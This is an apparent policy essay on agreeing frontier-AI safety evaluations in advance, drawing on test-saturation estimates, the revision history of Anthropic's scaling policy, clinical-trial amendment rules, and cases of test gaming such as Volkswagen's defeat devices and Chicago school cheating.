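A simple calculation shows how quickly a test can reach its ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a safety test is informative over *r* points of that scale. Models below the range fail nearly every task, and models above it solve nearly every task. The developer and reviewer agree on the test *L* years before release, when the best models are just entering the range. If the frontier rises by *g* points a year, it rises by *gL* points before the release, and it outruns the test when

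*gL* > *r*

They can therefore safely wait at most *r*/*g* years. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a test with a range of 7 points lasts six months, and one with a range of 28 points lasts two years. If progress were twice as fast, each would last half as long.

In practice, models can usually do some of the tasks already when the two sides agree on the test. If the best model is *s* points into the range, and better elicitation will add the equivalent of *e* points before release, the frontier outruns the test when

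*s* + *gL* + *e* > *r*

A hypothetical test might have a range of 20 points. The best model is already 4 points into it, and the testers expect better tools to add 3. That leaves 13 points, or about 11 months of progress. An agreement made six months before release would still be current at release, but one made a year before would be out of date.

The reviewer should leave a generous margin. The frontier rises in jumps as companies release models, so a single release can raise it by as much as the agreement allowed for several months. The index also averages many skills, and a dangerous skill may improve faster than the average. And *r* is hard to know in advance, because the top of the range is above every model that exists at the time of the agreement.

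Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. During a nine-month study, the frontier would rise by about 10 points. Results from volunteers working without AI stay useful for longer, which is another reason to collect them early.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

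ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a test can go from too hard to too easy. The test, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model in small interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares its efficiency with that of people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, described it as the only one of its kind that AI systems had not saturated. People could solve every puzzle, while frontier models scored under 1%.

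Two OpenAI models changed that within eight months:

| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% | No score |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score for its standard set-up, in which the model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software around it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% score in November also needed a special set-up.

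On the adapted set-up, scores on the test rose from floor to ceiling in under six months. If frontier capability was rising at 14 points a year, the test could distinguish between models only over a range of less than 7 points. It can still distinguish between models on the standard set-up.

A standard set-up allows a fair comparison between models, but an attacker can use whatever software works best. A reviewer who wants to know what a model could do in an attacker's hands needs the higher score obtained with the best software, and so has to plan around that version of the test, even though it goes out of date sooner.

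ARC-AGI-3 measures general problem-solving, and companies had strong reasons to do well on it. A private test of a dangerous skill may last longer because nobody is trying to beat it. But ARC-AGI-3 also shows that when every model scores near zero, you can't tell from the scores whether the next one will get 5% or 95%.

### Anthropic's criteria from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest trial in frontier AI of setting criteria in advance. No outside reviewer had to accept the policy, so it was never an advance agreement.

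In the first version, Anthropic (2023) divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger security and safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level up. It thought any definitions of later levels would almost certainly not last, so it promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level. It also committed to pausing training or delaying release if its safeguards weren't ready.

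Under one criterion, a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded on 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving without human help. Anthropic would test for the next level every three months, and also whenever effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed to make its tests trigger early enough that effective compute could still grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. As in the shelf-life calculation, the margin has to be larger than the progress expected between tests.

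Parts of this scheme lasted only a year. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the tasks named in the policy without first updating the policy. It called the original tasks placeholders and believed the new ones were better. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. It had also finished one round of testing three days late, which seems trivial compared with the other two problems.

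Version 2.0 of the policy, published that month, dropped prespecified evaluations and instead required Anthropic to make a case that its models were far enough below each threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the best tests changed too often for the company's board to approve them beforehand.

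In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of the change, a critic at SaferAI, a nonprofit, complained that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague ones. For example, it had replaced the 50% score with the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Others pointed out that the old number was less precise than it looked. The 2023 policy set a pass mark but described its five tasks as examples that would almost certainly change a great deal.

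In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because it said dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Two months later, just after narrowing a security requirement, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the policy now had general thresholds for the level above ASL-3 but not the detailed warning tests promised in 2023. Anthropic replied, accurately, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a defined process for making changes, though that process was Anthropic's own.

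### Version 3.0

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its remaining thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the general commitment to pause when it couldn't make its models safe enough. It argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone, according to Futurism. In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised a public list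 of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

The July 2026 text, version 3.4, says Anthropic cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and calls instead for a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research and can't yet make that argument. It must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that capable and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

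Even without specific tests, the thresholds have needed revising. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated research at compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress overall or more productive researchers, so in April Anthropic specified the former. In July it decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI was speeding up research but other things were slowing it down by as much. If these questions had still been open when the results came in, two sides with opposing interests would have argued about both.

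### Karnofsky's reasons and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, thought the original had assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models. In practice, there was a grey zone in which a company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Anthropic entered that zone for the risk from biological weapons in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky said Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused in the grey zone would seem alarmist and persuade nobody.

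Karnofsky also thought rigid requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, staff concentrated on a few measures, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems, and may have neglected less glamorous ones. The higher levels seemed to require protection against government hackers, which he didn't think Anthropic could achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. But he credited the policy with making the company much better at resisting jailbreaks, a goal that was difficult but achievable.

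Karnofsky's most worrying reason concerns pressure on the risk assessments. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have forced it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He was defending the new policy, so he had a motive to find fault with the old one. But his admission is believable, because few companies would volunteer that their risk assessments were under this kind of pressure.

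Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and thought other companies might weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. They valued the new risk reports, though they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

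Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred that Anthropic retreat openly rather than quietly, but he thought it had broken a promise that people had relied on. He quotes an Anthropic researcher who had insisted to a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for making the promise.

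The critics have a good case. The 2023 policy allowed the board to revise it, but it also stated in bold type that Anthropic was committing to pause, except in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version added the broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Someone who read the original could reasonably have expected more than Anthropic delivered.

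Mowshowitz also objects that, under the new text, Anthropic asks for a strong argument and presumably decides for itself whether its own argument is strong. He wouldn't trust other AI companies to judge theirs either, but he sees a danger in giving a government an arbitrary veto over releases.

### What an outside reviewer would have changed

The strongest evidence in this history against agreeing tests in advance is that Anthropic's tests went out of date, which a reviewer could not have prevented. If the best tests changed too often for the company's own board to approve them, an outside institute with fewer staff and less knowledge of the model could easily be slower.

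However, Anthropic was trying to look much further ahead than an advance agreement needs to. It wrote its first ASL-3 criteria in September 2023 and first applied ASL-3 protections 20 months later. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the frontier would rise by about 23 points in that time, though the estimate only goes back to September 2024. A test agreed six months before release only has to stay useful through a rise of about 7 points, and the developer already knows roughly how large the model will be.

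Anthropic gave up the pause commitment for a different reason. It feared falling behind its competitors, and an outside reviewer's approval of every test would not have removed that fear. A regulator with authority over all the leading companies could reduce it. Anthropic says in its current policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. The company thus accepts the idea of an outside judge, but it doubts that anyone can specify the tests far in advance. That favours agreeing the argument template early and the individual tests later.

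The grey zone is less of a problem for a pass criterion than for a public warning. Anthropic couldn't persuade others that its models were dangerous, but it still applied the stronger protections because it couldn't rule the danger out. A criterion that puts the burden of proof on the developer makes that decision automatic.

A reviewer would have made the most difference when Anthropic changed its rules. The tasks Anthropic substituted in 2024 may well have been better, but outsiders had to take the company's word for it. Karnofsky wanted it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard. A company that judges its own reasons can't show outsiders that it has achieved this, but a reviewer could have compared the old tasks with the new ones and recorded why it accepted the change.

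Anthropic could have tried at least one part of an advance agreement in 2024, the review of a proposed evaluation protocol, though it might answer that no suitable reviewer existed. In that year's discussion, one of its employees said they knew of no third party that could carry out a proper audit. Someone from METR replied that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity or expertise. METR couldn't promise thorough evaluations at short notice for every leading company, but reviewing a protocol would take much less work.

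## Rules for changing an agreed plan

If agreed tests can go out of date within months, a developer and a reviewer will sometimes have to change their plan before release. But a developer whose model is about to fail the agreed tests also has a reason to ask for a change, and may argue for it just as convincingly as one whose tests are out of date. The same problem arises when drug researchers want to change a trial that is already running, and regulators have detailed rules for such changes.

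### What people knew when they made the change

Before a trial of Eliprodil, a drug for severe head injuries, researchers were unsure how patients on the placebo would fare, so they didn't know how many patients they needed. They planned to check the number partway through by pooling the two groups' results, without looking at who had received the drug. They then raised it from 400 to 450.

The FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) uses this trial as an example of a change based on non-comparative data. Pooled figures don't show whether the drug is working, so a planned change based on them has little or no effect on the risk of a false positive. A comparative analysis keeps the groups apart, so a company might see that the drug seems to help only younger patients and then want to drop the older ones. The FDA strongly discourages companies from making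 such an unplanned change before discussing it with the agency.

New information can also come from outside the trial, such as a side effect found in another study. The FDA often accepts changes made for such reasons, but it notes that if the company has seen comparative results, it is hard to be sure the outside information was the only reason for the change.

An AI developer will usually have seen some results before it asks for a change, because it tests its checkpoints throughout training. For example, it might ask to replace a hacking test because a new paper has exposed a flaw in it, when someone only looked for the paper because of last week's bad score. The developer should therefore include in every request all the scores it has seen on that test and similar ones. The reviewer can also hold back some exercises until the end, so that nobody has results on them before then.

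Even an honest change may need a statistical correction. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* simulated clinical trials that switched their main outcome for outside reasons. In some settings, about 6% of trials produced false positives when the analysis ignored the switch. A corrected test reduced this to about 2.5%.

### Looking at the results more than once

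An adaptive trial is one whose plan allows for certain changes as the data come in. The simplest change is to stop early if the drug is clearly working. Researchers did this informally long before most of them had rules for it. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

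Each look at the data is another chance for a useless drug to seem effective. If researchers test at the 5% level every time, the overall risk of a false positive is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. The risk with five looks is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from the previous ones.

Group-sequential designs allow for repeated looks at the data by setting a stricter significance boundary for each look. Pocock used the same boundary throughout, 2.94% for two looks or 1.58% for five. He tried the five-look version on a real comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last look, the difference was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, and he called it interesting but inconclusive. O'Brien and Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and close to 5% at the end, which suits researchers who don't want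 to stop a trial based on a small amount of early data.

Both methods require researchers to fix the number of looks beforehand. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. Researchers treat the 5% as a budget and choose a function *α*(*t*) that gives the amount they may have spent once a fraction *t* of the data is in. One of the functions in *Sequential monitoring of response-adaptive randomized clinical trials* (2010) behaves like O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries:

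*α*(*t*) = 2{1 − Φ(1.96/√*t*)}

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. When all the data have been collected, *t* = 1 and the formula gives the full 5%.

Suppose the researchers look at the results halfway through and at the end. At *t* = 0.5, 1.96/√0.5 is 2.77 and the formula gives 0.56%, so they stop early only if the *p*-value is below 0.0056. That leaves 4.44% for the final look. The final boundary is about 4.8%, higher than 4.44%, because some of the flukes that would cross it would already have stopped the trial halfway.

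An early look therefore has very little effect on the final analysis. According to the FDA, a single look of this sort reduces the average number of patients by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as expected. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a much larger reduction in a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients. The trial crossed its boundary at the first look, when 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed follow-up.

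Researchers using alpha spending can add or reschedule interim looks at the data, but not because of the results they have seen. If a result falls just short of the significance boundary, bringing the next look forward for that reason raises the risk of a false positive again.

A similar problem arises when a developer fails an agreed test, retrains its model and tries again. In the invented pass criterion for attacks on water companies, a model passed if it solved nine or fewer of 60 exercises, and a model only slightly too dangerous to pass had a 4.5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer gets two attempts with fresh exercises, that chance could reach 9%. Lowering the limit to eight would keep it below 5% for two attempts, and lowering it to seven would keep it below 5% for five. With a limit of eight, a much weaker model that solves 10% of such exercises on average would pass on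 its first attempt 86% of the time and within two attempts 98% of the time. The developer therefore loses little from the stricter limit, but the two sides have to agree the number of attempts before the first one.

Ciolino and colleagues explain that interim checks don't increase false positives if they can stop a trial only for failure, so these checks don't need a statistical correction. Researchers stopped SHINE, an American trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, when 1,151 of the planned 1,400 patients had enrolled and the treatment was plainly not helping. A developer can likewise test every checkpoint to decide whether to start preparing a safety argument based on safeguards, provided that a good score on a checkpoint never counts as a pass.

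### Who may see the interim results

The FDA strongly recommends that only independent experts see comparative results during a trial. These experts usually sit on a data monitoring committee, and the statisticians who prepare its figures work separately from the people running the trial. The committee tells the company whether to continue the trial or make a planned change, generally without sharing the comparative results.

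Even the decision to enlarge a trial can reveal its results, because someone who knows the formula for the increase can work backwards from the new size to the drug's apparent effect. The FDA therefore suggests telling hospitals only that the trial hasn't yet reached its recruitment target. The FDA generally doesn't take part in the planned decisions, but it expects companies to tell it about any unplanned change.

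International rules are less settled. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and drug companies, endorsed E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trial designs, for public consultation on 25 June 2025. When its assembly met in June 2026, it adopted only one final guideline, which was on another subject, and scheduled its next meeting for November, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that drug companies mostly liked the draft but objected that it seemed to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a conventional one.

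The people who judge a proposed change can be kept blind in this way, even though the AI developer can't. The developer has to see how the model is doing in order to train it. The reviewer could ask two specialists whether a replacement test is as demanding as the old one, without showing them the model's scores on either, so that they wouldn't know which answer would help the developer. A small institute may struggle to find two specialists who haven't already seen the scores.

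### Approving changes to medical software in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI often want to keep improving the software after they start selling it. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes when it reviews the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the latest version of the FDA's guidance, recommends that the plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes (the description of modifications), the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, test and introduce them (the modification protocol), and an assessment of their likely effects (the impact assessment).

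For a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the description might say that the manufacturer will retrain it on images from new models of scanner. The protocol would specify the scans used to test each new version and the share of strokes that version must detect. The impact assessment would cover whether retraining could make the program worse on images from older scanners, and how the manufacturer would notice.

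If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer can then release it without another application. It might well need a new application to use the program on children, which the plan doesn't mention. The FDA's guidance sets out when a change still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). To judge how much work these plans save, one would need to know how many manufacturers use them and how many later changes stay within the plans.

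A frontier developer could use such a plan for changes it expects to make. For example, it will probably retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, and it may give the model new tools. For each change, the two sides could agree which tests the developer has to repeat. The list would be longer than for the stroke program, because retraining can affect many parts of a general-purpose model's behavior. The plan would not cover changes that neither side foresaw.

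### Five candidate rules

The following rules combine the two approaches. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. Every version of the plan has a number and a date. Each change comes with the marked-up text, the reason for it and a list of the relevant results each side had seen.
2. Named events reopen the part of the plan they affect. They include a checkpoint score outside the forecast range, a leak of the exercises, a test close to its ceiling, a better method of elicitation and a change in how the developer intends to release the model.
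3. Either side may add a test at any time. Removing a test or a safeguard, or making either less demanding, requires the reviewer's written consent.
4. The plan expires after six months unless both sides renew it, much as an aircraft application expires after a few years.
5. If the two sides can't agree on a change within ten working days, the last agreed version stays in force. If the reviewer explains in writing why an agreed test can no longer support its claim, that claim goes to a full review.

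The third rule is deliberately one-sided. An extra test can't make it easier for a dangerous model to pass, but it gives a safe model another chance to fail, and a reviewer who disliked a company could keep adding tests. A bad result on a test that the reviewer added after seeing the final scores should therefore lead to an investigation rather than an automatic refusal.

Replacing a test means adding one and removing another, so it also needs consent. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the tasks named in its policy. Running the old and new tasks on the same model would have let outsiders compare them.

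The fifth rule keeps the old version of the plan in force during a disagreement so that neither side gains by holding out. If a dispute suspended the plan, a developer could block any test its model was failing by disputing it. The reviewer can still stop relying on a test it no longer trusts, but it has to give reasons and then carry out a full review.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

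Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets out how well the company must protect a model's weights from theft. Before 14 May 2025, the standard covered every kind of insider except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a foreign government's control. That day, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

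Anthropic called this a "minor revision". It recorded the date and effect of the change in its public log, with a marked-up copy of the policy, but mentioned no new evidence about insiders in the entry.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, gives some support to the company's side. Anthropic applied the Level 3 standard to the model as a precaution and expected its first attempt to be imperfect. It had also made theft harder for insiders, for example by requiring two people to authorise certain actions and limiting how much data can leave its systems. The report describes the standard as protection against attackers who don't work for a state, so it makes sense to leave out employees whom a government controls.

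That reasoning doesn't cover a skilled employee who steals the weights for money or for a criminal gang, with no state behind them. The standard covered such a person until 14 May. The timing also invites the criticism that Anthropic lowered the requirement because it was about to miss it. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true, since only the company knew how its defences against insiders were progressing. The change is like changing a drug trial's outcome measure after seeing comparative results. Soon after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Anthropic had also decided to prepare for ASL-3, so it had some time to raise the problem.

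Under the candidate rules, Anthropic would have needed a reviewer's consent for the change. The reviewer would have asked what had changed about the threat. If nothing had, the reviewer could have refused, or allowed an exception for a few months while Anthropic strengthened its controls. Ten working days from 14 May would have ended after the release date, so without a quick decision the old wording would have applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic would then have had to show that it met the old standard or delay the release.

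That could have been too harsh. Stopping a sophisticated insider is very hard for a company whose researchers need access to the weights, and the old wording may have required more than any developer could deliver. A strict rule might also discourage companies from adopting a higher standard before they have to. But Anthropic adopted the higher standard because it couldn't show that the lower one was enough, and a developer in that position shouldn't be free to decide alone what the higher standard requires.

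### Whether amendments bring back the late review

Reviewing amendments could use up the time that early agreement saves. In the hypothetical ten-week review, early agreement saved five weeks. If the developer asked for five changes in the last month and the reviewer spent a week on each, the changes would use up all five weeks saved.

The fifth rule prevents most of this, because the reviewer doesn't have to decide on a request before release. It can let the ten days run out and judge the model by the existing plan. A request to loosen the plan then delays the release only if the developer chooses to wait for an answer.

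The reviewer can't ignore a surprise, such as a checkpoint that does far better than forecast on a hacking test. Repairing the plan at that point means a late review, which is justified because the model is not the one the two sides planned for. Later checkpoints resemble the finished model most closely, so serious surprises may well come near the end of training. Planning for surprises early also takes work. The FDA warns that preparing an adaptive trial can delay its start. It advises companies to request a binding agreement on a complex adaptive design only after extensive discussion, because 45 days may not be enough to review one. The dated versions of the plans would show how often they are reopened late. If most plans for frontier models were reopened in the last few weeks of training, early agreement would save little time.

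Anthropic published four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026, so a reviewer dealing with several such companies would need a quick way to handle minor edits. The two sides could agree that a clarification takes effect unless the reviewer objects within five days. The developer can't be the one to decide what counts as a clarification, though, since Anthropic described its May 2025 change, a footnote, as minor. The reviewer could check whether anything that would have failed under the old wording would pass under the new one, and require a full decision if so. The May 2025 footnote would have needed one, because a company with good defences against everyone except a skilled, dishonest employee would have failed before 14 May 2025 and passed afterwards.

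## Gaming a test that is known in advance

A developer that wants an easier test can ask to amend the plan. It can also keep the plan and use the months before release to prepare for the agreed tests. Some preparation improves the results without making the model safer.

### Three ways to get a better result

Carmakers know how regulators will measure a car's exhaust. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. A carmaker that wants a better result can build a cleaner engine, which is what the regulator hopes for. It can prepare only the test car, for instance by overinflating its tyres, which doesn't make the cars it sells any cleaner. Or it can cheat by writing software that detects the test and runs the engine differently until the test is over.

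The laboratory may record the same figure in all three cases. Telling them apart requires a second measurement that the carmaker hasn't prepared for.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles contained the software it had used to cheat on American emissions tests, according to Scientific American. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air, and controlling them somewhat reduces performance or fuel economy. Volkswagen's software applied the full controls in the laboratory and relaxed them on the road.

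In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine software in Volkswagen's cars. The software tracked measurements such as the time since the start and the distance travelled, and checked whether they fitted a standard test. If they didn't, it switched off some of the pollution controls. Regulators had published the test conditions so that an independent laboratory could run the same test fairly on any car, but Volkswagen's engineers could also learn from them what the software should look for.

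Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars ran cleanly in every one. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the American limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the worst cases at 40 times the limit.

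Once Contag and colleagues knew what the cheating code looked like, they searched for it automatically and found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions of the engine software, spanning eight years. They had chosen a control unit already involved in the scandal, so the proportion is weak evidence about cars in general. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

The British, German and French governments then tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by more than six times on average, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many of these carmakers argued that they hadn't cheated, because the rules let an engine relax its controls in some conditions, such as a steep climb. Whether they had cheated depended on how broadly one read that exemption. An evaluation plan for an AI model should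 be stricter and list every way the version under test may behave differently from the one on sale.

### Europe's fuel consumption figures

Carmakers can distort a test badly without a defeat device. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares Europe's official carbon dioxide figures with the fuel drivers actually burn. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) used 15 sources covering about 1.3 million cars. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39% above it for cars from 2017.

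*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) links this to regulation, citing Goodhart's law that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption was small and fairly steady until 2007, when the EU announced a limit on each carmaker's average emissions. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and the average fine for changing nothing would have been about €1,250 per car. From the fuel records of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers, Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the gap exceeded 50% for 2014 models and that about 65% of the improvement in fuel consumption since 2007 appeared only in laboratory tests.

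The rules made this easy. Carmakers paid the companies that ran the tests, and no rule expressly barred carmakers from modifying the test car. They removed optional equipment and wing mirrors and taped over the seams in the bodywork.

Not all of the gap came from tricks like these. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) attributes more than half of it to the freedom carmakers had in running the test. Some real technologies, such as systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still, also affect fuel use differently in the test than in everyday driving. But Tietge and colleagues report that earlier work in their series found that the gap jumped sharply when carmakers redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were designing for the test.

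Reynaert and Sallee's simulations also show that car buyers gained overall, even when they believed the misleading figures. Gaming the limit cost carmakers less than meeting it, and they passed on some of the saving in lower prices. This calculation excludes the climate damage, which affects everyone. An AI company's customers might similarly benefit from a gamed safety test, because they would get a more capable model sooner while other people suffered any resulting cyberattack. A reviewer therefore can't count on customers to complain.

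In September 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory test with one closer to real driving. ICCT's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* predicted that the new test would roughly halve the gap but warned of new loopholes. It also called for an on-road limit for carbon dioxide like the one Europe already had for air pollutants.

The new test helped at first. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) cites earlier studies of drivers' own records, which found a gap of about 8% for cars registered in 2018 and 14% for those registered in 2022. Fuel meters, required in new cars since 2021, show a larger gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average CO2 emissions of cars with a combustion engine, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, while their estimated real emissions fell by 1%.

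Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap. On the road in 2023 they emitted about five times the official figure, mainly because the official calculation assumes that people drive them on electricity much more than they do. Carmakers could benefit from that assumption by selling more plug-in hybrids, without manipulating anything. The EU plans to correct the calculation in 2027, but carmakers want it to cancel the change, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

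### Cheating in Chicago's schools

Schools have a similar problem when officials use exam results to reward or punish them. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched the Chicago public schools for teachers who had changed students' answers or given students the correct ones. They looked for classes that had both a large rise in scores followed by little or no gain the next year and a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. They estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

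In spring 2002 Chicago let them check the method. A few weeks after the normal exam, officials retested more than 100 classrooms under conditions in which teachers couldn't interfere. The table gives the average reading gain since the previous year, in points on the exam's scale.

| Classrooms | Gain on the normal exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
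| Suspicious answers but no large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The citywide average on the normal exam was 14.3. Students of apparently good teachers kept all their gains, while more than half the gain in the classrooms most suspected of cheating disappeared within weeks. The comparison sets gains on an exam that teachers had a strong reason to inflate against gains on one they couldn't tamper with. It detects cheating better than it detects narrow teaching. A class that had practised only this exam's style of question would probably have done well on a similar retest, and only a different sort of exam would show how little else the students had learnt.

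Cheating also depended on the incentives. From 1996 Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students reached the national norm in reading, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others. Jacob and Levitt warn about such "bright line rules", and an AI pass mark of nine exercises out of 60 is also a bright line rule. A developer whose checkpoints score 11 or 12 has the most to gain from gaming the test, so a reviewer who has time for only a few extra checks should use them on results near the pass mark.

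Statistical methods can miss cheating even with good data. Jacob and Levitt simulated a teacher who corrected six answers for half the class, and their method caught fewer than 60% of such cases. It wrongly flagged about 2% of good teachers who had raised scores by the same amount.

Some schools changed who took the exam. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, studied 41,803 incidents in which schools had suspended two students. Schools punished the weaker student more harshly all year, but the difference grew around exam time, and only in the grades that took the exam. Keeping weaker students out of the exam can raise a school's average without any improvement in teaching. An AI developer could similarly leave out inconvenient runs, which is one reason for a pass criterion to count an exercise with no usable attempts as solved.

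### Lazear's model of when to announce the questions

Keeping a test's content secret may prevent narrow preparation, but it may also discourage preparation altogether. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares an exam with police patrols on a road. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the risk of being caught is too small and slow down nowhere.

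A simple version of the model has *n* topics, of which the exam covers *m*. Learning a topic takes a student effort *c*, and missing a question on it carries a penalty of *K*. In this version, the examiner picks the topics at random, every topic takes the same effort, learning one doesn't help with another, and students sensibly weigh the effort of learning a topic against the expected penalty for skipping it.

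If the examiner announces the topics, a student learns those *m* topics as long as *c* < *K*, and ignores the rest. If the examiner keeps them secret, each topic has a probability of *m*/*n* of coming up, so the expected cost of not knowing it is *mK*/*n*. The student learns all *n* topics if

*c* < *mK*/*n*

and learns none otherwise.

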